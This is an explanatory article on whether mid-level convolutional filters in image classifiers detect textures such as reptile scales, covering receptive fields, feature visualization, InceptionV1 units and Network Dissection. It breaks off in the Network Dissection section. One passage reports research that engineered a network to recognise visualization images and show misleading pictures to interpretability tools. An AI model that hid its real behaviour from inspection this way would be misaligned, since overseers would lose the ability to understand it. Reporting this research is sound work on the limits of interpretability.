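# Texture sensitivity in convolutional filters: do scales, skin and other repeating surface patterns drive image classifiers?

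## Filters, mid-level layers and what counts as texture

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the output of the previous layer. Training adjusts these numbers over many labelled photographs until the last layer gives the right label as often as possible. After training, filters in the first layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and units in the last layers respond to whole kinds of object. Researchers often describe filters in the layers between, called mid-level layers, as detectors of reptile scales, fish patterns or coral. Such a description leaves open whether the filter really detects scales, and whether the network's label "snake" depends on the scales in the picture.

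Most of the evidence concerns a handful of well-known networks. The oldest is AlexNet. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto, and it won an image-recognition contest in 2012. It is small enough to work through by hand, with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three layers in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before.

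### From pixels to an activation map

In an example image of five by five pixels, 1 is bright and 0 is dark, and the bright pixels are staggered a little like bricks or scales. The filter is two by two pixels, with weights of −1 in its left column and 1 in its right column. Convolution places the filter at each position in the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath and adds the four results. In the top left corner, the filter's left column covers two dark pixels and its right column covers two bright ones, so the sum is 2. One pixel further right, all four pixels are bright and the sum is 0. Each sum, after passing through the rectifier described below, is an activation, and the grid of activations is the filter's activation map.

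```
image        sums           rectified    pooled
0 1 1 0 1     2  0 -2  2    2 0 0 2      2 2
0 1 1 0 1     0  1 -1  0    0 1 0 0      2 0
1 0 1 1 0    -2  2  0 -2    0 2 0 0
1 0 1 1 0     0  1 -1  0    0 1 0 0
0 1 1 0 1
```

The rectifier replaces every negative number with zero, so a place where the image goes from bright to dark, the opposite of what the filter matches, gives the same output as a place with no edge. Pooling takes the largest value in each two-by-two block. The pooled map shows whether a block contains a strong match, but not exactly where.

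Real networks add a learned constant before the rectifier, and their filters span more channels than this one. A conv1 filter spans the photograph's three colour channels. A filter in a later layer spans a stack of maps from the layer below, so it can combine edges in several directions into something like the curved rim of a scale.

### How many scales fit in a receptive field

The receptive field of an activation is the patch of the input image that can affect it. In the example above it is two pixels wide before pooling and three pixels wide after. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general rule. Write k for the width of a layer's filter or pooling window and s for its stride, the number of positions it moves at a time. Then the receptive field is

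r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

Each layer widens the patch by k − 1 steps, and larger strides in earlier layers make each step cover more pixels. For conv3 in AlexNet, including the two pooling layers before it, the patch is 1 + 10 + 8 + 32 + 16 + 32 = 99 pixels wide. The last column of the table assumes a snake with scales 8 pixels across in the photograph.

| Layer | Width (k) | Stride (s) | Pixels per step | Receptive field (pixels) | Whole scales across |
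|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 19 | 2 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 51 | 6 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 67 | 8 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 99 | 12 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 131 | 16 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 163 | 20 |
| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 195 | 24 |

The final value of 195 matches the one Araujo, Norris and Sim list for AlexNet. A conv1 filter covers only a little more than one scale, so it cannot respond to the pattern the scales form together. A conv3 filter covers 144 scales (12 by 12), and a conv5 filter covers 400.

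AlexNet takes in images 227 pixels wide, of which a conv3 receptive field spans 44 per cent and a conv5 receptive field 72 per cent. A conv3 filter cannot cover the outline of a crocodile that fills the frame, but it can cover a small lizard on a large rock. So a filter's place in the middle of the network does not by itself rule out a response to outlines.

These widths are upper limits. Pixels near the centre of the patch influence the activation more than pixels at the rim because they have more paths to it through the network. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that this influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve and that the area with meaningful influence fills only a fraction of the theoretical patch. If that area were half as wide as the patch at conv3 (a figure chosen only for illustration),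 it would still span six scales, which is plenty for a repeating pattern.

Receptive field size constrains later networks much less. Araujo, Norris and Sim give final receptive fields of 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,311 for Inception v3, and the last two are wider than the networks' usual input images. For networks like these, receptive field size is therefore a poor guide to what a deep filter can respond to.

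### ImageNet and its scaled classes

A filter's responses depend on its training images, which for the networks discussed here come mostly from ImageNet. The ImageNet version in common use dates from a 2012 contest. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*, it has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, plus 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked that each one matched its label.

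The class list has 35 reptiles, excluding triceratops: 17 snakes, 11 lizards, 5 turtles and 2 crocodilians. It also has 16 fish, though the five sharks and rays and the one eel don't look scaly in a photograph. Brain coral and honeycomb bring the total to 53, a little over 5 per cent of the list. The total depends on which classes are included, since armadillo, pineapple, artichoke, chain mail, tile roof and stone wall also have repeating surfaces.

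Training on these reptile classes could plausibly produce a filter for scales, because training changes weights in ways that reduce classification errors. At roughly 1,280 pictures per class, the reptiles supply about 45,000 training images, and a filter that responded to scales could help to separate them from the other 965 classes. It might also help to tell snakes apart. A snake has hardly any fixed outline, because it may lie coiled, stretched out or half under a leaf. King snakes and garter snakes also have much the same outline, but their skin patterns differ more.

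But this argument only covers what would reduce errors in training. Colour bands, head shape or the sand under a sidewinder would also reduce errors, and the network may have learned to use those instead. The same list also includes tile roofs and chain mail, which is a reason to expect filters that respond to rows of overlapping curves in general, not just to reptile scales.

BagNets, networks that Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge designed so that no receptive field exceeds a fixed size, provide some evidence that small patches are enough to classify images. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, report that the right class was among the network's five best guesses 70.0 per cent of the time with patches of 9 by 9 pixels, about the size of one 8-pixel scale. This rose to 80.3 per cent with 17 pixels and 86.4 per cent with 33, compared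 with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. So a network can reach most of ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without relating distant parts of an object to each other, though this doesn't show that ordinary networks work that way. A 33-pixel patch may also contain more than texture, such as an eye or a piece of outline. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, later concluded from experiments with altered images that standard networks depend mainly on such local shapes.

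### Texture, global shape and local shape

That disagreement is partly factual and partly about how terms are defined. Texture is a surface pattern whose local statistics stay roughly the same from place to place. The statistics might be average brightness, contrast, or how often one dark line follows another 8 pixels away. Two patches from a python's flank have similar statistics, but a patch from its flank and one from its head do not. Global shape is an object's outline and the arrangement of its parts. Local shape is the contours and parts visible in a small patch, such as an eye, a claw or the edge of a single scale.

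Geirhos and colleagues define texture in nearly the same way, as a region with "spatially stationary statistics", and note that the repeating element may itself be an object. A picture packed with bottles side by side is a texture of bottles, even though each bottle has a shape. The same is true of scales, which each have a shape but together form a texture.

Burgert and colleagues define texture by repetitive patterns, high-frequency local variation and fine surface detail. They define shape as the information in spatial arrangement and structural contours, including local shape at the level of parts. A feature can fit both definitions. For example, the scales on a snake's back form a repetitive pattern, and the rim of each scale is a contour.

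Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, instead distinguish texture from shape by repetition. They define texture as a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, as in a honeycomb or a dishrag. Shape is geometry that does not repeat, and local shape is limited to distinctive substructures "not repeated across the object". By these definitions, a snake's scale with hundreds of copies around it is texture, including its rim, while the snake's eye is local shape. For their test images, they chose brain coral as one of the classes that people recognise mainly by texture.

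Two groups could agree on everything that happens inside a network when it classifies a snake and still report opposite results. If a filter responds to the curved rim of each scale and the network's answer depends on that filter, Kim and colleagues would have to call this reliance on texture, while Burgert and colleagues' wording would equally allow it to be called reliance on local shape.

In experiments, whether an animal's scales count as texture often depends by default on how large they appear in the photograph. To weaken local shape, Burgert and colleagues cut an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a six-by-six grid and shuffle the pieces, each about 37 pixels wide. Most scales that are 8 pixels wide stay whole, with their neighbours still around them, so the procedure in effect treats them as texture. In a close-up of the same animal where each scale is 50 pixels wide, no scale fits inside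 a piece, so the shuffle breaks up every one.

Kim and colleagues' definition seems cleaner for sorting stimuli because it gives each feature one label, but it misses a distinction that matters for studying what a filter responds to. A filter that matches one curved rim and a filter that matches the regular spacing of many rims would both count as texture filters, though only the second needs the repetition. Distinguishing them requires an image of a single isolated scale.

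### Four claims about scales

"This filter detects scales" can mean several things, and people slide easily from one to the next. There are at least four claims in play:

1. A filter responds to scales.
2. The filter responds to scales more than to other things.
3. A layer carries information about texture.
4. The classifier's decision depends on that information.

Evidence that a filter responds to scales is easy to get, because high activations on pictures of scales are enough. The two-by-two filter in the example above would qualify, since it gave its largest possible output at three places on the staggered pattern. But it is a plain edge filter and would do the same on a picket fence.

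To show that a filter prefers scales, one has to compare its activations across a wide range of other pictures, including near misses such as chain mail, roof tiles and honeycomb. Even when a filter is a good clue to reptiles, most of its strong responses can be to other things, because reptile pictures are rare. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so 1,750 of its 50,000 pictures show reptiles. If a filter responded strongly to 90 per cent of those and to only 5 per cent of the rest, it would respond strongly to 1,575 pictures of reptiles and about 2,400 of other things.

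To test whether a layer carries texture information, researchers usually train a simple classifier on the activations of all its filters together and check whether it can tell textures apart in new pictures. Running the same test on raw pixels or an untrained network shows how much training the network added. The classifier can succeed even if no single filter is selective, because the information may lie in the combination of many filters that each respond to several things. Its success also does not show whether later layers use that information. Burgert and colleagues note, from earlier work on shape, that deeper layers contain shape features that classification does not consistently use, and the same could be true of texture.

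To test whether a classifier's decision depends on scales, researchers can alter only the scales in the picture, or switch off the filters that respond to them, and see whether the answer changes. Both methods need a control that does as much damage to something else, because a network may fail on an altered picture just because it looks unlike the training data. If the answer changes more than it does under the control, that is good evidence that the decision depends on scales. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence against dependence, because a snake's head may be enough to identify it once the scales are gone, even if the scales contributed before.

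Burgert and colleagues also distinguish dependence on texture from preference for it. When a picture combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, a network may classify it by texture because the picture contains more texture than shape. This does not necessarily mean that the network depends on texture in ordinary photographs.

Averages over all of ImageNet can hide how much a network relies on scales to recognise reptiles. The 35 reptile classes make up 3.5 per cent of the validation set, so if removing scales made a network misclassify every reptile and changed nothing else, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 3.5 percentage points. Results for single classes are more informative. Burgert and colleagues found unusually high reliance on texture in classes including the sidewinder, the stingray and the American alligator.

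## Pictures that excite single filters

Researchers usually arrive at a name such as "scale detector" by collecting images that strongly activate a filter and looking for what they have in common. They can compute these images from scratch, which is called feature visualization, or search a photo collection for the ones that activate the filter most.

Most of this work uses InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which Google researchers published in 2014. It has three ordinary convolutional layers followed by nine blocks, named 3a, 3b, 4a to 4e, 5a and 5b. Each block runs filters of several widths in parallel.

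### Starting from noise

In training, the photographs stay fixed and the weights change. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and compute the gradient of the chosen activation, which gives for every pixel how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. They move each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat. If I is the image, A(I) the activation and η the size of the step, then each round is

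I ← I + η · ∂A/∂I

A can be a unit's activation at one position or the sum of its activations over the whole image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the whole channel for most of their pictures. The two-by-two edge filter from the previous section shows why this choice matters a great deal for texture. At a single position, the gradient darkens the two pixels under the filter's negative weights, brightens the two under its positive weights and leaves the rest as noise (dots below). For the whole channel, the best image contains as many edges as possible.

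```
one position     whole channel    activation map
. . . . . .      0 1 0 1 0 1      2 0 2 0 2
. 0 1 . . .      0 1 0 1 0 1      2 0 2 0 2
. 0 1 . . .      0 1 0 1 0 1      2 0 2 0 2
. . . . . .      0 1 0 1 0 1
```

The stripes give an average activation of 1.2, while an image with one edge down the middle gives 0.4. So the picture produced for the filter shows a texture, even though a single edge is enough to activate it. The picture for a filter that detects the rim of one scale could likewise be full of scales.

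Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report that optimization without restrictions gives images full of noise and meaningless fine patterns, which excite the network but don't occur in real life. Stripes one pixel wide are an example. Pooling and large strides seem to be partly responsible, because they leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Researchers therefore regularize the optimization by adding restrictions that favour more natural images. They may blur the image at each step or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. They may also shift, rotate or rescale the image a little before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes build up. The strongest restriction is to train a separate model on photographs and search only among images that this model can generate.

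These methods affect how the picture for a scale filter would look. Blurring suppresses noise, but it also suppresses sharp edges, which make up most of the pattern in small scales. Using a model of photographs makes the picture realistic, but if it shows a whole snake, the snake may have come from that model rather than from the filter.

### Searching through photographs

The companion method uses existing photographs instead of optimizing an image. Researchers run a collection of photographs through the network, record the unit's activation for each one and keep those with the highest activations. These photographs show what excites the unit in practice, but each contains many things at once. If a unit responds to rippled sand, its top photographs might all show sidewinders on sand, and an observer could easily conclude that it responds to scales. An optimized image is better for separating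 what causes the response from what merely accompanies it, but it usually shows only one extreme case, whereas a photo collection also includes weaker responses and more variety.

Unit 143 in layer 4a shows how the two methods correct each other. The first computed image had two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then computed several images at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur texture seemed a better description. The photographs broadly fit that description, though one showed a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur to excite the unit.

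The extra term compares images by their Gram matrices. A Gram matrix is a table of how strongly each pair of filters in a layer responds together, summed over all places in the image:

G(i, j) = Σ aᵢ(x, y) · aⱼ(x, y)

The sum discards position, so moving a pattern to another corner of the image barely changes the table, while changing the texture changes it a lot. Pushing the pictures to differ can also introduce things unrelated to the unit, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give eyes as an example.

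Looking only at the photographs that excite a unit most can be misleading, because the unit may respond to scales at full strength and to many other things at half strength. To guard against this, Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, divides the range from zero to the highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and draws random photographs from each.

### InceptionV1 layer by layer

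The appendix to *Feature Visualization* covers every unit from 3a to 5b and picks out a few in most layers as examples.

| Layer | Description or example units |
|---|---|
| 3a | Simple textures |
| 3b | More complex textures, still very local |
| 4a | Bookshelves; dog eyes; text and rivets; birds |
| 4b | Architecture; fluffy rope; trees; billiard balls |
| 4c | Palm trees; wheels; dogs on leashes; houses |
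| 4d | Dog snouts; primates; snake heads; restaurant dishes |
| 4e | Turtle shells; ice cream and bread; cat fur; sombreros |
| 5a | Candles; balls; brass instruments; traffic lights |
| 5b | Mostly nonsensical collages |

Google Research's announcement of the article (2017) describes the sequence as edges, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. This sequence is broadly right, but the texture stage partly reflects the method. Units in 3a have small receptive fields, so a whole-channel picture repeats the preferred patch, as it did with the stripes. The appendix also reports texture detectors beyond 3b, as late as 4e, mostly for complex surfaces such as ice cream, bread and cauliflower.

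Of the 24 captioned units, two concern reptiles and none concerns fish or coral. The closest to coral is probably cauliflower. The overview gives a caption and a computed picture for the snake-head unit, but a snake's head has a distinctive shape, so even a correct caption would be little evidence that the unit responds to scales. For layers 4d and later, the appendix recommends checking the varied computed images and the photographs, because some units in those layers react to several unrelated things.

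### The turtle-shell unit

The turtle-shell unit in 4e is the best candidate for a detector of reptile surfaces. The appendix reports, without explanation, that it also reacts to fretted instruments such as guitars.

The unit may respond to a pattern that turtles and guitars share. Dark seams divide a turtle's shell into plates, and the strings and frets on a guitar's neck form rows of small rectangles, so a unit that responded to a grid of crossing lines would respond to both. It could also be responding to the rounded outline of the shell and the guitar's body, or to two unrelated things.

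Photographs of ordinary objects could test some of these explanations. If the unit responds to a grid, it should respond to a guitar's neck without the body, to lattice windows and to wire fences. Violins have strings and rounded bodies but no frets, so they should excite it much less. Leatherback turtles are also a useful test because they have long ridges instead of hard plates. If the outline matters, a smooth shell with its plates painted over should still excite the unit, and so should a guitar's body without the neck.

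The name "turtle shell" could mislead. ImageNet has five turtle classes and three classes of fretted instruments (acoustic guitar, electric guitar and banjo), with 50 validation photographs per class. If the unit responded strongly to all of these photographs and no others, 250 of its 400 strong responses would be to turtles and 150 to instruments. The name would be wrong for three responses in eight, and an observer who looked only at the top nine photographs might see no guitars.

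### The first 1,056 units

In 2020 Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI sorted all 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers into families. The layers have 64, 64, 192, 256 and 480 units. According to a summary of the *Distill* article in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, 85 per cent of the first layer's filters fall into two simple families, for lines and for contrasting colours, while those in the fifth layer (3b) fall into more than a dozen.

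Texture units become a major part of the third layer, which has units for hatching and for coarse and fine patterns. A handful respond to one texture on one side of the receptive field and a different texture on the other. Units in 3a respond to simple fur-like patterns, and 3b combines them into detectors for fur that parts, like the hair on a person's head. Each detector's incoming weights arrange 3a units for different fur directions so that the directions converge.

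The fur detectors therefore don't fit neatly into the definition of texture. Each patch of fur is a texture, but at a parting the hair lies one way on the left and another way on the right, so the statistics change from place to place. A unit that detected scales converging on a lizard's snout would raise the same problem. Olah's team also suspect that fur detectors exist because ImageNet contains many dog breeds. It has far fewer reptile classes, which is one reason not to assume that an equally developed family of detectors exists for scales.

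Olah's team suspect that some of their families of units are real, but they call many others categories of convenience or say they have little confidence in them. They studied some units in enough depth to write whole articles about them, and many others for only a few minutes. Some units in 3b seemed to be on the way to detecting an animal's body part but responded to so many other things that the team could not describe them.

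Curve detectors in 3b have been studied most thoroughly. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists seven checks for them and notes that these would also work for other features. The right-hand column of the table applies the checks to a supposed scale detector.

| Check | Result for curve detectors | Equivalent for scales |
|---|---|---|
| Computed images | Curves | Scales |
| Photographs | Curves in the expected direction; weaker responses to less perfect ones | Scales; weaker responses to blurred or partly hidden ones |
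| Drawn images | Response to drawn curves, but no strong response to straight lines or sharp corners | Response to drawn scales, but not to bricks or chain links |
| Rotated photographs | Response fades and the unit for the next direction takes over | The same for scales pointing in different directions |
| Incoming weights | Smaller curves, placed along the larger one | Rims of scales, at regular distances |
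| Outgoing weights | Circles, spirals and other curved features | Snakes, lizards and fish |
| Weights set by hand | Similar behaviour to the original | Similar behaviour to the original |

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that even all seven checks leave open whether a curve detector has some rare second use. For the turtle-shell unit, the appendix offers only pictures, and these already include guitars. The curve detectors don't help with small scales, because they respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, while the rim of an 8-pixel scale has a radius of about 4 pixels.

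### Texture detectors and shape detectors in VGG-19

Other researchers measured directly whether units respond to texture or shape. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, studied VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers, all with filters three pixels wide. For each unit, they looked for a set of images that all excited it strongly and differed from each other as much as possible. They maximised

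L = Σ a(xᵢ) + α · Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ · min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here a(xᵢ) is the unit's activation for image i, and P(xᵢ) is the image's probability under a model of natural images. The last term is the distance between the two most similar images in the set, measured in the activations of the previous layer. With the average distance instead, the images could form two clusters at opposite extremes. The researchers set λ as high as they could while keeping average activation above 90 per cent of its maximum. Each image was the size of one receptive field, so this method avoids the tiling that whole-channel pictures produce.

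In layer conv3_1, unit 13 responded to a dark grid on a brighter background. It responded wherever the grid lay in its receptive field, at any angle and on a background of any colour, as long as the spacing of the lines stayed roughly the same. Unit 22 in the same layer responded to a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field. The circle could vary in size and colour but had to stay in that position. Cadena and colleagues call units like unit 13 texture detectors and units like unit 22 shape detectors.

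To measure the difference, the researchers computed an image twice as wide as the receptive field, optimized so that crops from it excited the unit as much as possible on average. The shift index is the average activation for these crops divided by the average for the unit's own best images. A texture detector should score close to 1 because it responds equally well wherever the crop falls. For shape detectors, they averaged pairs of a unit's best images pixel by pixel and measured how much activation remained. This helps separate shapes from textures because two slightly different circles average to something like a circle, whereas averaging two shifted grids destroys the pattern.

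Units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other, most clearly in the conv3 layers. Higher layers tolerated shifts less than lower ones. By the receptive field formula in the previous section, units cover 24 pixels in conv3_1 and 48 in conv3_4, the last layer in the study, which is three and six scales across if each scale is 8 pixels wide. Position was therefore starting to matter more even in layers where a receptive field holds only a few scales.

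The control with random weights supports the view that VGG-19 learned this tolerance in training. For trained units in conv3_1, Cadena and colleagues could make the images between 2 and 100 times more different from one another without losing more than 10 per cent of the activation. They could not do the same in an untrained copy. The result does not hold for all networks trained on ImageNet. They found hardly any texture detectors by this measure in the early layers of ResNet-50, which classifies about as accurately as VGG-19.

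A high shift index also doesn't show that a unit needs a repeating pattern. As the crop moves across the edge filter's best stripes, the activation alternates between 2 and 0, so the index is about 0.5. If pooling takes the larger of two neighbouring activations, every crop gives 2 and the index rises to 1, but a single edge still excites the pooled filter fully. Similarly, a unit that responded to one curved rim anywhere in its receptive field could be mistaken for a detector of scale texture. Testing the unit on an image of one isolated scale would distinguish the two, but the shift index doesn't include that test.

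Cadena and colleagues also found the effect illustrated by the toy stripes in a real unit, which responded to a circular pattern in the top right with rays pointing to the bottom left. Its large image looked like a field of slanted edges, with no circle. They point out that maximising a whole channel, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did, works in nearly the same way and often hides a unit's preference for shape.

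### Inverting a feature map

A much stronger claim about VGG-19 is in the title of a short earlier paper. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Every Filter Extracts a Specific Texture in Convolutional Neural Networks*, started from a photograph and recorded the activation maps of all the filters in one layer. At each place in the image, they added up the activations of all the filters, assigned the whole sum to one chosen filter and set the others to zero. For filter l, the target is

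target(c, x, y) = Σₖ aₖ(x, y) if c = l, and 0 otherwise

They then searched for an image whose activations matched this target as closely as possible. Two photographs, one of the Golden Gate Bridge and one of a riverfront, gave the same texture for the same filter. Textures from higher layers had more colours and more intricate structure.

The evidence for "every filter" is pictures for the first five filters in each of five layers, or 25 of the network's 5,504. The main problem, which a bigger sample wouldn't fix, is that the target requires one filter to respond wherever any filter responded to the photograph. In layer relu5_1, the target combines the activity of 512 filters. The search can only get close to such a target by repeating whatever excites the filter all over the image, so a filter for eyes would produce a texture of eyes.

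Inversion can therefore show which pattern goes with a filter, including its colours and fine structure, and that the pattern stays the same when the photograph changes. It can't show whether the filter needs repetition, because the method itself produces the repetition. It also can't show how the filter responds to ordinary photographs, in which other filters in its layer are active too. The same network contains Cadena and colleagues' unit for a circle in one particular place, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every filter extracts a texture.

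### Do the pictures predict activations?

A picture that explains a filter should help people predict what excites that filter. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). In each trial, participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The example images were computer-generated in some trials and photographs in others.

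The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82 per cent of the time with computed images and 92 per cent with photographs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. In a second experiment, 23 participants were right 72 per cent of the time with computed images and 91 per cent with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did only slightly better on units that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had picked as especially interpretable than on random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that the published pictures are not just unusually clear examples.

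The task was easier than naming a filter, though. Borowski and colleagues took the two new photographs from opposite ends of the unit's range to measure the best possible performance. If a unit's examples show snakes and the choice is between a snake and an empty sky, someone who thinks the unit detects scales will get it right, and so will someone who thinks it detects heads, coils or sand. A test that separated these descriptions would need images that resemble a snake in only some ways, such as a smooth-skinned eel and a tiled roof.

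Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the pictures computed by feature visualization can completely misrepresent what a unit responds to. They built a circuit of six units at the end of InceptionV1, two of which were already in the network, for example a unit for feathers and a unit for doughnuts. One of the new units could tell photographs from the images that arise during feature visualization with 99.49 per cent accuracy. The circuit passed on the feather unit's response to photographs but the doughnut unit's response to computed images, so feature visualization showed doughnuts for a unit that responded to feathers. When they did this to the whole last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy.

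The test on the unmodified InceptionV1 matters more here, because nobody has reason to tamper with a turtle-shell unit. The researchers computed pictures for the last layer's class units, ran them through the network and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. In the first two-thirds of the layers the computed pictures scored about 0, which means that the activations for a computed picture of a cat were no more like those for a photographed cat than the activations for a photographed pizza were. The score rose only in the last third.

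Scales in a computed picture of the class "king snake" are therefore weak evidence that photographs of king snakes excite the same mid-level units. The test is less direct for pictures of mid-level units themselves. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues chose the last layer because the correct meaning of each unit there is known. The same test on a supposed scale detector would need photographs of whatever the unit really detects, which is the point in dispute.

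Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that applies to any layer. A computed picture shows where a function reaches its highest value but reveals almost nothing about its values elsewhere. Suppose two units both peak at 10 for the same image of scales, so their computed pictures are identical. One could still give 9 for real snakes and 1 for guitars, while the other does the reverse. The researchers prove that for neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the images that activate a unit most and least can guarantee a correct guess even about whether a new image's activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. They recommend using such pictures to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. Photographs from the middle of a unit's range fill part of the gap by showing what produces values below the maximum.

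### Units that respond to several things

A polysemantic unit responds strongly to two or more unrelated things. The best-known one in InceptionV1 is unit 55 in layer 4e, the same layer as the turtle-shell unit. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Zoom In* argues that the unit responds to each of these separately rather than to some subtle feature they share, since the computed images show distinct whiskers, furry legs and shiny cars. The paper suggests that networks represent more features than they have units by spreading features over several units, which it calls superposition. If so, a network could represent scales well without any single unit that could be called a "scale detector".

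Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover such features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-scale network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of learned directions d,

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

where b is a constant and training pushes most of the strengths fᵢ(x) to zero for any given input. Gorton trained them on InceptionV1's first five layers, using activations from ImageNet. In 3b, unit 376 responds to boundaries, preferably with fur on one side. The autoencoder divided it into a general boundary feature and one for fur boundaries, which is the kind of separation that a unit for both scales and something else would need. It also split a unit for curves in two very different directions into one feature for each, plus a remainder that still responded to both. The remainder shrank when Gorton demanded more sparsity.

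Gorton calls this a very early report and presents selected examples. The shrinking remainder is also ambiguous, because stronger pressure towards sparsity might separate features that the network uses together. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) extends the approach to layers 4a to 4e with a variant designed to leave fewer features permanently inactive. An autoencoder applied to the turtle-shell unit might produce separate features for shells and fretboards, or one feature for both. A single feature would be more informative, because it would have formed despite the pressure to split.

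In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the cat-and-car unit had one meaning after all. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata thinks it responds to pointed, V-shaped contours, which cat faces and car fronts share. V-shaped flames and fox faces also excite it, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These negative examples are stronger evidence than more cat images would be, because it is easy to find a description that fits only the strongest responses.

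The evidence for the wider claim that most neurons have one main function comes from counts in language models. Cammarata estimates that this holds for roughly 90 per cent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B, counting positive and negative activations separately, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *I Can See Everything*. For the older GPT-2 XL, the figure was about 70 per cent in a random sample of 500. Cammarata calls the language-model audit preliminary, and a technical companion paper was still to come when IBTimes UK reported on the essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that language-model neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. These studies don't give a percentage for InceptionV1, but Cammarata's new reading of unit 55 makes it seem more plausible than it did in 2020 that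 a shared pattern of crossing lines explains the turtle-shell unit.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. For questions about scales, the definition matters more than the count. A unit that detects only crossing lines would qualify as having a single meaning, but it would respond to turtle shells, guitars and garden fences.

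## Matching filters to labelled textures

A picture of what activates a filter still needs a person to name it, and two people may choose different names. If people have marked which parts of thousands of photographs show grass, wheels or stripes, a program can instead compare those marks with the places where the filter responds and pick the label that fits best. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) developed a procedure that does this for every unit of a network.

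### Network Dissection step by step

The procedure uses Broden ("broadly and densely labelled"), a collection that merges several older ones into more than 60,000 images with 1,197 labels for scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to single pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel in a dark spot on a cat's leg may be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

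For each unit, the program goes through five steps:

1. It runs all the Broden images through the network and stores the unit's activation maps.
2. It sets a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all places in all the maps. Each unit gets its own threshold, because one unit's activations may peak at 5 and another's at 500.
3. It enlarges each map to the size of the labelled image, filling the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values. A conv3 map in AlexNet has only 13 by 13 values, so this step matters a good deal for fine patterns.
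4. It marks every pixel at or above the threshold as active.
5. It compares the active region M with the region L of each label.

The comparison is the intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two regions overlap divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums run over all images with at least one label from the same category as the label being scored, so a unit's score for "striped" uses only images with a texture label. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its IoU is above 0.04, and if several labels pass, the unit gets the one with the highest score. The cut-off is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share just under 8 per cent of their area. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

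### Texture labels cover whole images

Broden's textures come from the Describable Textures Dataset, which Mircea Cimpoi and colleagues published in 2014. According to *Explorations in Texture Learning* (2024), the dataset has 5,640 images, with 120 for each of its 47 labels. The labels are adjectives, such as "bubbly", "polka-dotted", "honeycombed" and "scaly", that describe how a surface looks rather than what it belongs to, so "scaly" is not specific to reptiles.

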